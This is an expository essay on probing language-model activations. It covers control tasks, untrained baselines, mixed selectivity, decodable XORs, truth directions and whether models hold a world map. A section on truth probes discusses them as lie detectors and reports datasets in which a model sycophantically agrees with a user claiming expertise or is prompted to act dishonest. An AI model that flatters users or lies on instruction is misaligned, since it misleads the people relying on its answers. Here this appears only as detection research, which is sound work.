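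Geography shows why we have to ask how easily information can be extracted. An unambiguous city name determines the city's latitude, so in the sense of mutual information the word "Oslo" already contains it. But nobody can work out 59.9 degrees from those four letters without some geographic knowledge. If a probe trained on other cities can place Oslo, the network has supplied part of that knowledge, and a measure that assumes perfect probes misses this contribution. Probing for latitude is therefore still worthwhile despite the theorem, but the claim that "the activations contain latitude" is empty until the researcher specifies what kind of probe can read it. A linear probe is one reasonable choice, because later layers also read the residual stream through linear maps.

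### Networks that have learned nothing

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a score requires training. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared recurrent networks trained on several language tasks with networks whose weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. The probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. When they used the full dataset of about 50,000 labelled sentences, they scored 97.0% on part-of-speech tags for the best of the trained networks and 93.8% for an untrained one. Giving each word its most common tag scored 89.9%.

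The gap between trained and untrained networks widened when the probes had less data. With 1% of the training sentences, the best trained network reached 94.8%, but the untrained one fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% for the most common tag. Zhang and Bowman hypothesized that untrained networks preserve information about which words surround a given word, and that a probe with enough data memorizes these word patterns along with their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and the untrained networks did better than all of the trained ones.

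Other measures also separate trained from untrained networks when accuracy barely differs. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained recurrent network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's embedding layer with random matrices, tagging accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

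A spatial layout can be decoded from vision networks that were never trained on space. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, placed a simulated agent in a virtual laboratory room and captured its view in 24 directions at each of 289 locations. They fed these images to networks designed for object recognition, then fit linear regressions from the activations to the agent's coordinates, heading and distance from the nearest wall. Trained on views from 30% of the locations, the probes predicted all three at new locations with much lower error than random guessing or always choosing the middle of the range. This held for convolutional networks and vision transformers, whether their weights were trained or random.

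Luo and colleagues argue that such spatial codes arise in any sufficiently complex system. They also found many units that met neuroscientists' criteria for place cells, which respond when an animal is in a particular spot. Removing the units that best fit these criteria hurt decoding about as little as removing the same number of units at random.

Their result is strong evidence against inferring a learned map from a successful probe on images. It is weaker evidence that complexity produces maps, because the images change smoothly as the agent moves. Random features can preserve this smoothness, which lets the probe interpolate between sampled locations. The resulting coordinates apply to the whole room, but the position information comes from the images. If the locations form a 17 by 17 grid, about nine in ten have at least one immediate neighbour in a random 30% sample.

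An untrained language model cannot get Oslo's latitude in this way, because latitude is not a smooth function of a city's name. A large gap between trained and untrained models is therefore expected for geography. The gap shows that the information came from training, but not how the network stores it. Static word embeddings are a harder baseline to beat, because they are also trained on text.

### Properties the task does not require

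Training may also leave information in a network that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training set, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They compared networks trained on this set with others trained on the same number of examples with mixed tenses.

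The probes, which had a hidden layer of 200 units, predicted tense almost equally well whether the network was trained only on past-tense pairs or on mixed pairs. For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, probe accuracy was 82.79% with past-tense pairs and 82.93% with mixed pairs, with chance at 50%. The results for the grammatical number of subjects and objects were similar. Memorizing particular verbs or nouns couldn't explain this, because the target words in the probe's test set did not appear in its training set.

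Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that all the networks started with. These static word embeddings already distinguish tenses. When the same architecture started training with random vectors instead, its probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. In synthetic tasks, Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks encoded, well above chance, properties that varied randomly with respect to the training task.

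These experiments weaken the case that a network uses whatever a probe can decode from it. A probe's success doesn't show that the network needs the property for its task, or even that the task caused the network to encode it. The experiments apply less directly to large language models, because their training task is so broad. A model could well predict the next word of an article about Norway better if it encodes that Oslo is in the north. But a model can benefit from many such facts without having a use for latitude as a single number.

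### Recent experiments combine the controls

The original control task is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, gives each distinct word a random part of speech, as Hewitt and Liang did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a looser version in which inputs get random labels, without mentioning that a word must keep its label. Without that rule, the control cannot detect memorization on held-out items.

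Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, used permuted labels, untrained networks and baselines that see only the input. They gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches, listing the type and numerical parameters of each element. One linear probe classified the relation between two elements, such as parallel, tangent or unconstrained. Another classified whole sketches as having too few constraints, too many, or the right number. Scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

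| Method | Relation between two elements | Status of whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Decision trees on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe on untrained models | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear probe on pretrained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Training added only 0.041 to 0.051 to the score for the status of the whole sketch, compared with 0.174 to 0.220 for the local relations. Most of the apparently global knowledge was available from random transformations of the input. Someone who saw only the pretrained scores might conclude that the models had learned the status of the whole sketch at least as well as the local relations. Each architecture had only one random initialization, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the pattern was the same in all eight models.

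The decision trees, a flexible nonlinear method, nearly matched the pretrained models on the relations too, so the information was in the input, and pretraining had made it accessible to a linear probe. Pretraining also reduced the number of labels needed. With 400 labelled pairs, linear probes on three of the pretrained models scored between 0.611 and 0.627, while the trees scored at most 0.484.

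The permuted-label control provides much less evidence. Liang and colleagues report selectivities of 0.558 to 0.597 for the relations, which implies that the permuted-label probes scored about 0.12, the level of chance. Any probe would be expected to score at chance on this control, because the test pairs came from sketches outside the training set.

### Group labels pass every control

Suppose again that a language model's activations encode only which country each city is in. If differences between countries account for 95% of the variance in latitude among cities, a linear probe that predicts each city's latitude as the average for its country reaches an R² of about 0.95 on held-out cities.

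This probe would pass all the controls. If an experimenter shuffles the latitudes among all the cities, R² falls to about zero because a city's new latitude is unrelated to its country. The shuffle destroys the group structure along with any global structure, so R² drops whether the model has a map or a list of countries. The online code is short because the probe needs only a few cities from each country. An untrained copy of the model fails because it hasn't learned which country each city is in, and a classifier that sees only the letters of the names also does poorly. The controls correctly show that the model learned something about geography, but not whether it learned a map or a list of countries.

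A shuffle that takes the groups into account is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected something beyond position.

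The equivalent for latitude is to shuffle the real values among cities in the same country. A probe that only adds up country labels would score about 0.95 both before and after the shuffle. A drop in the score would show that the probe also uses differences within countries. But the probe could get those differences from features for smaller regions, such as northern Norway, or from a separate north–south direction for each country. Neither would give the network a single axis on which to compare Oslo with Nairobi.

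## Can a probe assemble a global variable from separate local features?

Two small examples show how a probe can add up separate features into what looks like a single variable, and which tests expose it.

### Latitude from country labels

Suppose a network's activations record only which country a city is in. There is one coordinate per country, equal to 1 for cities in that country and 0 for all others. The training set has two cities in each of three countries, at latitudes of 8 and 12, 38 and 42, and 58 and 62 degrees north. A linear probe with an intercept and a very small ridge penalty learns

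predicted latitude = 36.7 − 26.7x₁ + 3.3x₂ + 23.3x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three country coordinates. Its predictions are 10, 40 and 60 degrees, the average for each country, and every city is within 2 degrees of its prediction. The squared errors add up to 24, compared with 2,557 for predicting the overall mean every time, so R² is about 0.99.

Within any one country, R² is zero. If we add a fourth country, with cities at 18 and 22 degrees south, the probe predicts the training mean of 36.7 degrees north for both cities and is wrong by 55 and 59 degrees. This happens because the new country's coordinate was 0 for every training city, so the ridge penalty leaves the weight on that coordinate at zero. If the network had a single latitude coordinate instead, a probe trained on the same six cities would place the new ones correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark ran this kind of test on Llama-2 by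 holding out whole countries.

A probe can fail on the fourth country even when the activations contain a latitude direction that would have worked. If the network also has country features, and the activations vary much more along those than along the latitude direction, ridge regression relies mostly on the country features, which don't help with new countries.

### One direction for every combination

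The same thing can happen with two yes-or-no properties. Suppose a network reads statements that are either true or false, and either about cities or about something else. It has a purely conjunctive code, in which each of the four combinations has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. A probe for truth gives each direction a weight and classifies a statement as true if the weighted sum is positive.

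| Statement | Weight after training on all statements | Weight after training on cities only |
|---|---|---|
| True, about cities | +1 | +1 |
| False, about cities | −1 | −1 |
| True, about something else | +1 | 0 |
| False, about something else | −1 | 0 |

The probe trained on all four combinations is always right. The probe trained only on cities performs at chance on other topics, because its training data contains no information about the other two directions. But the two probes are equally accurate on held-out statements about cities, so an experimenter who tested only those would see no difference.

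In a factorized code, by contrast, truth has one direction and topic has another. The four combinations form a rectangle, and the step from false to true is the same for both topics, so a probe trained on cities also works on the other topic. But no linear probe can detect whether the two properties match, which is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem from the earlier example with coordinates of +1 and −1.

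Neuroscientists have studied this problem for a long time, because animals solve tasks that require it. Suppose a monkey sees one of two pictures, then one of two test pictures, and must respond only if they go together. Let x be 1 if the first picture is A and 0 if it is B, and let y do the same for the second. No weighted sum of x and y works, but adding a neuron that computes xy, and so fires only when both pictures are A, solves the problem:

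response = 1 − x − y + 2xy

This equals 1 when the pictures match and 0 when they don't. Such a neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that its response to one variable depends on the value of another. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that these neurons give the prefrontal cortex a major computational advantage, because the number of responses a linear readout can produce grows exponentially with the number of mixed neurons. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* adds that mixed codes encode information more reliably and efficiently, even without a linear readout. Conjunctive features may therefore be useful to a network.

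### Testing on new combinations

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, developed measures that distinguish conjunctive from factorized codes. Two monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images brought a reward. After every 50 to 70 trials, the rules switched without warning, which changed the correct action for all four images and the reward for two of them. Each set of rules is a "context", which the monkeys could infer only from recent events. After seeing some images under the new rules, they responded better than chance to images they had not yet seen under those rules, which shows that they had inferred the context.

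Context, reward and action together define eight conditions. There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four, and each division, or dichotomy, is a variable that a classifier might decode. Three of the 35 are context, reward and action, while most of the others have no obvious meaning. Bernardi and colleagues calculated three quantities:

- Shattering dimensionality is the accuracy of a linear classifier averaged over all 35 dichotomies, with trials from every condition in both the training and the test set.
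- Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is accuracy on conditions absent from training. The classifier trains on three conditions from each side of a dichotomy and then classifies the remaining two. The score is the average over all choices of the held-out pair.
- The parallelism score measures whether the steps from one side of a dichotomy to the other point in the same direction. Pair each of the four conditions on one side with one on the other, and draw a vector between the average activity in each pair. The score is the average cosine between the four vectors, for whichever of the 24 possible pairings gives the highest average.

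The two steps from false to true are perpendicular in the conjunctive example above (cosine 0) and parallel in the factorized example (cosine 1).

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Just before a new image could affect the neurons, most of the 35 dichotomies were decodable in all three areas, but few had a CCGP above chance. CCGP was above chance for context and reward on the previous trial in every area. For the previous action, it was above chance only in the two frontal areas, although the action was also decodable in the hippocampus. Decoding accuracy and CCGP differed most clearly after the image appeared, when a linear classifier decoded context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before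 the image, accuracy was also about 90% but CCGP was about 80%, so the same decoding accuracy occurred with two quite different arrangements of neural activity.

CCGP for context fell when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the frontal areas. The average drops in ordinary decoding accuracy were 0.053 to 0.069. These were not significant, but their uncertainty was about three times as large. The experiment therefore can't rule out a similar decline in both measures, so it doesn't establish that only the abstract arrangement matters for behaviour.

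An artificial network gave a cleaner test because the researchers chose what it had to learn. They trained it to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as small or large. In the last hidden layer, a linear classifier could decode all 35 balanced dichotomies of the digits, with an average accuracy of 96%. Only the two dichotomies in the training task had a CCGP significantly above chance. A probe trained on an arbitrary dichotomy, such as 1, 2, 4 and 7 against the rest, would therefore have succeeded even though the task didn't require that distinction.

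Researchers now use these measures on language models too. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) calculates ordinary accuracy, CCGP and parallelism for the same 35 dichotomies of eight conditions.

### How much mixing breaks transfer?

The conjunctive and factorized codes are two points on a scale, and a little algebra shows what lies between them. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let the activation be

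(a, b, c·ab)

The product ab is +1 when the properties match and −1 when they differ, so the third coordinate carries their XOR, with a strength set by c. At c = 0, the four points form a square and a linear probe cannot decode XOR. When c is above zero and large compared with the noise, a linear probe can read XOR from the third coordinate.

Now train a probe for a using only cases where b = +1. The two training points are (1, 1, c) and (−1, 1, −c). The boundary that separates them with the widest margin is perpendicular to the line between them, so the probe's score is the first coordinate plus c times the third:

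score = a + c²·ab

Where b = +1, the probe's score is (1 + c²)a, and the probe is always right. Where b = −1, its score is (1 − c²)a. With c = 0.5, the score's magnitude falls from 1.25 to 0.75 but its sign stays correct, so transfer is perfect even though XOR is also decodable. With c = 1, the score where b = −1 is zero, and the probe performs at chance there. The four points are then all equally far apart, which is the conjunctive code again. With c above 1, the probe is always wrong where b = −1. The parallelism score is (1 − c²)/(1 + c²) for c up to 1, which gives 1 for the square, 0.6 at c = 0.5 and 0 for the conjunctive code.

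There is thus a loose trade-off between separating many combinations and generalizing across them. Bernardi and colleagues found a wide range of distorted squares that do well on both, and their recordings fell in this range. Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the image and about 0.88 afterwards, higher than a perfectly factorized code with the same CCGP would allow.

If the training set includes both values of b, the third coordinate's contributions cancel and the probe learns a alone, even when c is greater than 1. A probe trained on varied data can therefore find a shared direction that it would miss if trained on narrow data.

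Transfer may also fail for reasons unrelated to XOR. Suppose b shifts the activation along the same axis as a, giving the points (a + b, b). A probe trained where b = +1 puts its boundary at 1 on the first axis. Where b = −1, the points lie at 0 and −2, so the probe puts both on the same side and scores 50%. Yet subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives a in every case. The probe's AUROC would be 100%, because it still ranks the points correctly. A low CCGP accuracy can therefore mean that a shared direction exists but the threshold has moved. The example also shows that high parallelism doesn't guarantee transfer, since changing a moves the activation by the same vector for both values of b.

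### XORs in language models

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, expected that XORs of unrelated properties would not be decodable from language models' activations, and ran an experiment to show this. He took 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Chicago is in Madagascar", and their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the pairs and "Bob:" in front of the other half. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the full stop at the end of each statement.

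One target was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word *not*", which has no obvious use for the model. Linear probes decoded it almost perfectly, along with every other XOR tested. Another researcher tried a similar experiment with product reviews on a different model, and got above 90% for the individual properties but at most 75% for their XOR. That is no better than a probe that could compute only OR, which would reach 75% because OR and XOR disagree in one of the four cases. The effect may therefore be weaker in other models or with more varied text.

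XORs could be decodable for several reasons. A network with many nonlinear steps might make them decodable by accident. Small random networks can do this, but Marks repeated the experiment on a copy of LLaMA with shuffled weights and concluded that chance alone did not explain the result. XORs might also be a by-product of useful features. If a and b are 0 or 1 and the network computes f, which is 1 only when both are 1, then a + b − 2f is their XOR. The network need not compute f itself, since a probe could combine many features that correlate with it. A related possibility is that a and b interfere with each other. If the attention heads that carry a also carry b, the activation for a will differ slightly when b is present, and a probe in thousands of dimensions can detect the difference. Finally, some XORs may be useful to the network, which could process negation by combining a property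 with the presence of "not".

No model can make the XOR of every combination of its features linearly decodable. A set of n independent properties has 2ⁿ subsets, each with its own XOR, and a theorem by Forster implies that decoding all of these XORs linearly takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 properties. The finding can therefore hold only for some XORs, perhaps those of a few prominent properties.

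Decodable XORs are a problem for probes trained on narrow data. If all the training statements are about geography, a truth probe may learn a mixture of "true" and "true XOR about geography", and nothing in the training data would reveal this. Keeping the topic constant as a control therefore makes the problem worse. Its size depends on c. In Marks's data, the presence of "not" lay along the direction of greatest variance and "Alice" along the third greatest, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked well on Bob's, as expected if the XOR is weak, but transfer from plain statements to negated ones was noticeably worse.

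Nonlinear operations may also reduce parallelism for concepts that a model does need. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) measured how parallel the vectors from words to their translations are in a small Gemma 4 model, for 18 pairs of languages. The average cosine in the final layer was 0.207. Replacing the feed-forward activation in one block raised the cosine for all 18 pairs, to an average of 0.242. This small rise left most of the departure from parallelism in place.

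### Truth and negation

Researchers have studied this question most in truth probes, partly because people hope to use them as lie detectors. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported linear directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones and transfer across datasets, including to negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

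The two findings can be compatible. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at each layer on simple factual statements and tested them on the negated versions. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers transferred well.

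The algebra above suggests why. Let a be the truth of a statement and b whether it is affirmative. For statements about cities, their XOR is whether the city is in the country. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but Paris is in France. A layer that has matched the city with the country but has not yet processed the "not" would have a strong XOR component and a weak truth component. This is the case where c is above 1 and transfer is reversed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negation in 2024 by finding a two-dimensional truth subspace instead of a single direction.

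Reversed transfer also changes what counts as a good score. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers given only the wording of the statements. On most of the truth datasets, the wording classifiers scored close to chance, which supports the claim that the probes use more than word choice. But on a transfer test, a wording classifier can score well below chance. One trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored 0% on statements that one number is smaller than another, which would happen if it had learned to call a statement true whenever the first number was big. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 7%, which suggests that it mostly tracked which number was larger. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%, which is far above the wording classifier but barely above chance, so it gives little support to a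 single truth direction for both relations.

### Does one truth direction serve all topics?

Ying and colleagues tested transfer across a wider range of statements, covering five types: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type generalized well to the others. This is the strongest evidence for a shared direction, because a probe trained only on definitions could not have learned to add up separate directions for fiction and ethics. The researchers warn that a language model wrote most of the statements, which may have introduced cues common to several types.

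Probes trained on the other data transferred poorly to two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of only about 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones, and that training on one domain fails to find the general ones.

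This conclusion runs into the same difficulty as the country labels. Suppose there are K topics, each with its own perpendicular truth direction, which is inactive for the other topics. Let the activation of a statement on topic k be t·dₖ, where t is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and dₖ has length 1. The pooled probe w = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K gives

w · t·dₖ = t

for every topic, since all the other products are zero. It classifies every training topic perfectly, yet the network has no general notion of truth, and on a new topic the score is zero. With nine topics, the pooled direction would still have a cosine of one third with each specific direction. Success on held-out statements cannot separate this from a real general direction if every topic was in the training set.

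In the dataset with the dishonest prompt, the researchers count a true statement as a lie because it violates what the user asked for. The correct label therefore matches truth in the other factual datasets and reverses it under this prompt, so it is the XOR of truth and the instruction to be dishonest. A probe that succeeds in both settings must use something other than literal truth. Marks's results suggest that such XORs may often be decodable, so the pooled probe's success is weak evidence that both settings share one truth direction. The reversed labels help explain why a probe trained on this dataset scored an AUROC of only 0.28 on the five ordinary types.

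Leaving a whole topic out of a probe's training data and testing on it would distinguish a general direction from a sum of local features. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on all tasks except one and tested them on the one left out. Performance dropped substantially in every domain. The researchers then searched for the best combination of the other tasks' probes, using the target task to choose the weights, and it did no better. If truth had been a general direction plus task-specific noise, a combination of six probes should have recovered much of it. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) likewise found that the directions from incorrect to correct answers were nearly perpendicular for science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters, no cosine was above 0.31, and most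 were between −0.17 and 0.17.

Directions with a low cosine can still share a component, however. Suppose each task's direction has length 1 and is the sum of a common component of length g and a task-specific component, with the task-specific components perpendicular to each other and to the common one. The cosine between any two tasks' directions is then g². A cosine of 0.16 therefore corresponds to a common component of length 0.4, which a probe trained on many tasks might be able to isolate.

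Cosines between the weights of trained probes are even harder to interpret. If two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the activations vary only along the first coordinate, the cosine is −0.98 but the probes rank every item identically. Ying and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting each direction in the cosine by how much the test data vary along it. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If one probe is accurate on those data, another whose outputs correlate with it will be accurate too.

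Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) challenges the assumption that every language model has a consistent truth direction, and concludes that simple supervised probes are enough to find it in models that do. Training after pretraining also matters. Ying and colleagues report that probes trained on other kinds of truth detect sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

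To find out which directions the model uses, the same researchers shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured how the log-probability of the correct answer changed relative to a wrong one. Shifts along the domain-specific directions raised this relative log-probability by 0.05 on average, while a shift along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific directions, and only those affect the output. But these effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions. Shifting along the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the relative log-probability even more, so the general direction's negative effect may come only from a sycophancy component.

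## Do language models contain a map of the world?

Geography is the best-studied case in which researchers have left whole groups out of a probe's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names, three of places and three of dated items (people, works and headlines). They fit ridge-regression probes to Llama-2's activations for these names. The world dataset includes cities, lakes and buildings with at least 5,000 views on English Wikipedia over three years, so it leans toward the English-speaking world.

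The table gives R² on held-out names, at a layer 60% of the way through the network. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 256 units.

| Dataset | Names | Target | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
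| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The linear probe predicts coordinates almost as well as the nonlinear one. But a linear probe could also predict them by summing country features, so the comparison can't distinguish a map from a list of countries. R² rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Adding a question about the place's coordinates to the prompt changes R² little, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowers it.

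### Leaving out a country

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the country-label objection against their own result and tested it by leaving out one country at a time. They scored the probes by proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a given place's true position than that place's own prediction is. Chance performance is 0.5. By this measure, an error of 500 kilometres counts for more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

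For the 70B model, the average proximity error was 0.071 when the training set included other places from the same country and 0.164 when it included none. The smaller models had similar errors in the second case, 0.170 for 7B and 0.156 for 13B. Leaving out an American state raised the error from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures affected dates much less, raising the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

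On a plot of the probe's predictions for Llama-2, countries missing from the training data lay in roughly the right direction from the centre of that data, but not in the right place. If the model had only independent country labels, the probe would have put all the missing countries at the same point, as in the earlier example, so the strictest version of the objection is wrong for Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They call the result weak evidence for this, because a hierarchy of regional features could also produce it.

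Suppose a probe locates Oslo by adding the contributions of a "Scandinavia" feature and a "Norway" feature. If the probe is trained without Norwegian places, only the Scandinavia contribution is left, which moves the prediction north but not to the right latitude.

They also left one type of place at a time, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data. The 70B model's error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so cities and landmarks largely share the directions the probe uses. This test rules out separate codes for each type of place, but not country labels, because a "Norway" feature could apply to both Norwegian cities and Norwegian lakes.

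### Principal components and single neurons

A probe with 8,192 weights has ample capacity to memorize its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes on only the first few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The rank correlation between predictions and true values rose quickly as they added components, while R² rose more slowly. They conclude that space and time account for enough variance to appear in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs further components to convert the model's ordering into degrees and years.

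A dozen components cannot represent 200 independent country directions, which is some evidence for a more compact code. But they could represent a dozen broad regions, or the few countries that account for most of the names.

To look for signs that the model uses information about place and time, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these neurons tracked location or date quite well by themselves, for every type of name in the datasets. No one had trained the neurons on coordinates, so the probe could not have created the ordering in their activations.

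They then intervened on a few neurons in the 7B model. One neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks, and fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Setting one "space neuron" to zero worsened the model's predictions most in passages about climate, such as the codes geographers use for tropical climates. When a second space neuron was set to zero, seven of the ten worst-affected predictions were of words naming Europe or a part of it, as in "the highest mountain in Europe". The first neuron could be using something like latitude, but the second looks more like a feature for being in Europe. These interventions show that individual neurons matter for some geographical predictions, but they do not test a whole coordinate system.

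Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the model uses a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which each place would be a combination of the nearest reference points at several scales, such as continent, country and city. If so, the local-feature and map explanations partly overlap, because a fine enough mesh of local features works as a map.

### An atlas and a globe from the same activations

A blog post called *There is a globe in your LLM* repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same place names, then trained a second set of probes to predict positions on a globe. For latitude φ and longitude λ, the targets were

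x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

On held-out places, the average distance between the true and predicted points, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres). The author used only places whose country the model could name, which excluded about 7,000 of the original 40,000.

Finding both maps in one set of activations is informative because neither is a linear function of the other. For places spread evenly around the equator, a straight-line fit from longitude to x explains none of the variance, since x rises from −1 to 1 and falls back again as longitude goes from −180 to 180 degrees. The best linear fit from x and y to longitude has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. The exact numbers would differ for real places, which are unevenly spread. If a model had directions only for latitude and longitude, a linear probe would recover those two coordinates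 well but positions on a globe poorly.

The success of both probes suggests that the activations contain many features that each cover part of the world. With enough such features, a probe can fit an atlas, a globe or any other smooth function of position. It could also do so with country labels or the mesh. The probes' success therefore does not show that the model uses one of the two maps rather than the other.

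### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion. He argued that a correlation between activations and locations is not a map, and pointed out that the published figure puts many North American cities in the Atlantic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed asking the model for the distance from one of the misplaced cities. If the model used this map, its answer should reflect the wrong position. Davis strongly expected that it would not. He also noted that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, even though the two ends meet.

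The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they look. When a name is ambiguous, a probe that minimizes squared error predicts a point between the possible locations. If an activation is compatible with both Boston, Massachusetts, and Boston, Lincolnshire, that point is in the ocean. The globe probe also partly addresses the point about longitude, since its coordinates wrap around. Davis's test is still a good one because it checks whether the model's answers contain the same errors as the probe's map.

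Marcus also objected that the finding was not new. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from latent semantic analysis, an early method of deriving word vectors from text. Several later studies predicted coordinates from static word embeddings. One of these, from 2015, ranked places well but did not evaluate absolute values, according to *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. However, Gurnee and Tegmark did not try static embeddings on their own 39,585 places.

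### The same places without a language model

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) ran this comparison on the world places and the historical figures. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors, which ignores word order and uses no network. With the original training and test split, the probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding. The vectors contain many regional traces. For example, the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", while the names of western places have vectors closer to those of American universities.

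Two towns with the same name get the same average of word vectors, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, learned from its links and the words around them. The next table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. To get the correlation within countries, he subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, so a probe whose predictions depended only on the country would score zero.

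| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

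A static vector for the right article thus matches Pythia's R². For year of death, such vectors reach 0.80, close to Llama-2-7B's 0.82. Barenholtz concludes that we cannot tell from a high score on held-out items whether a probe has found a model of the world or fixed associations between words.

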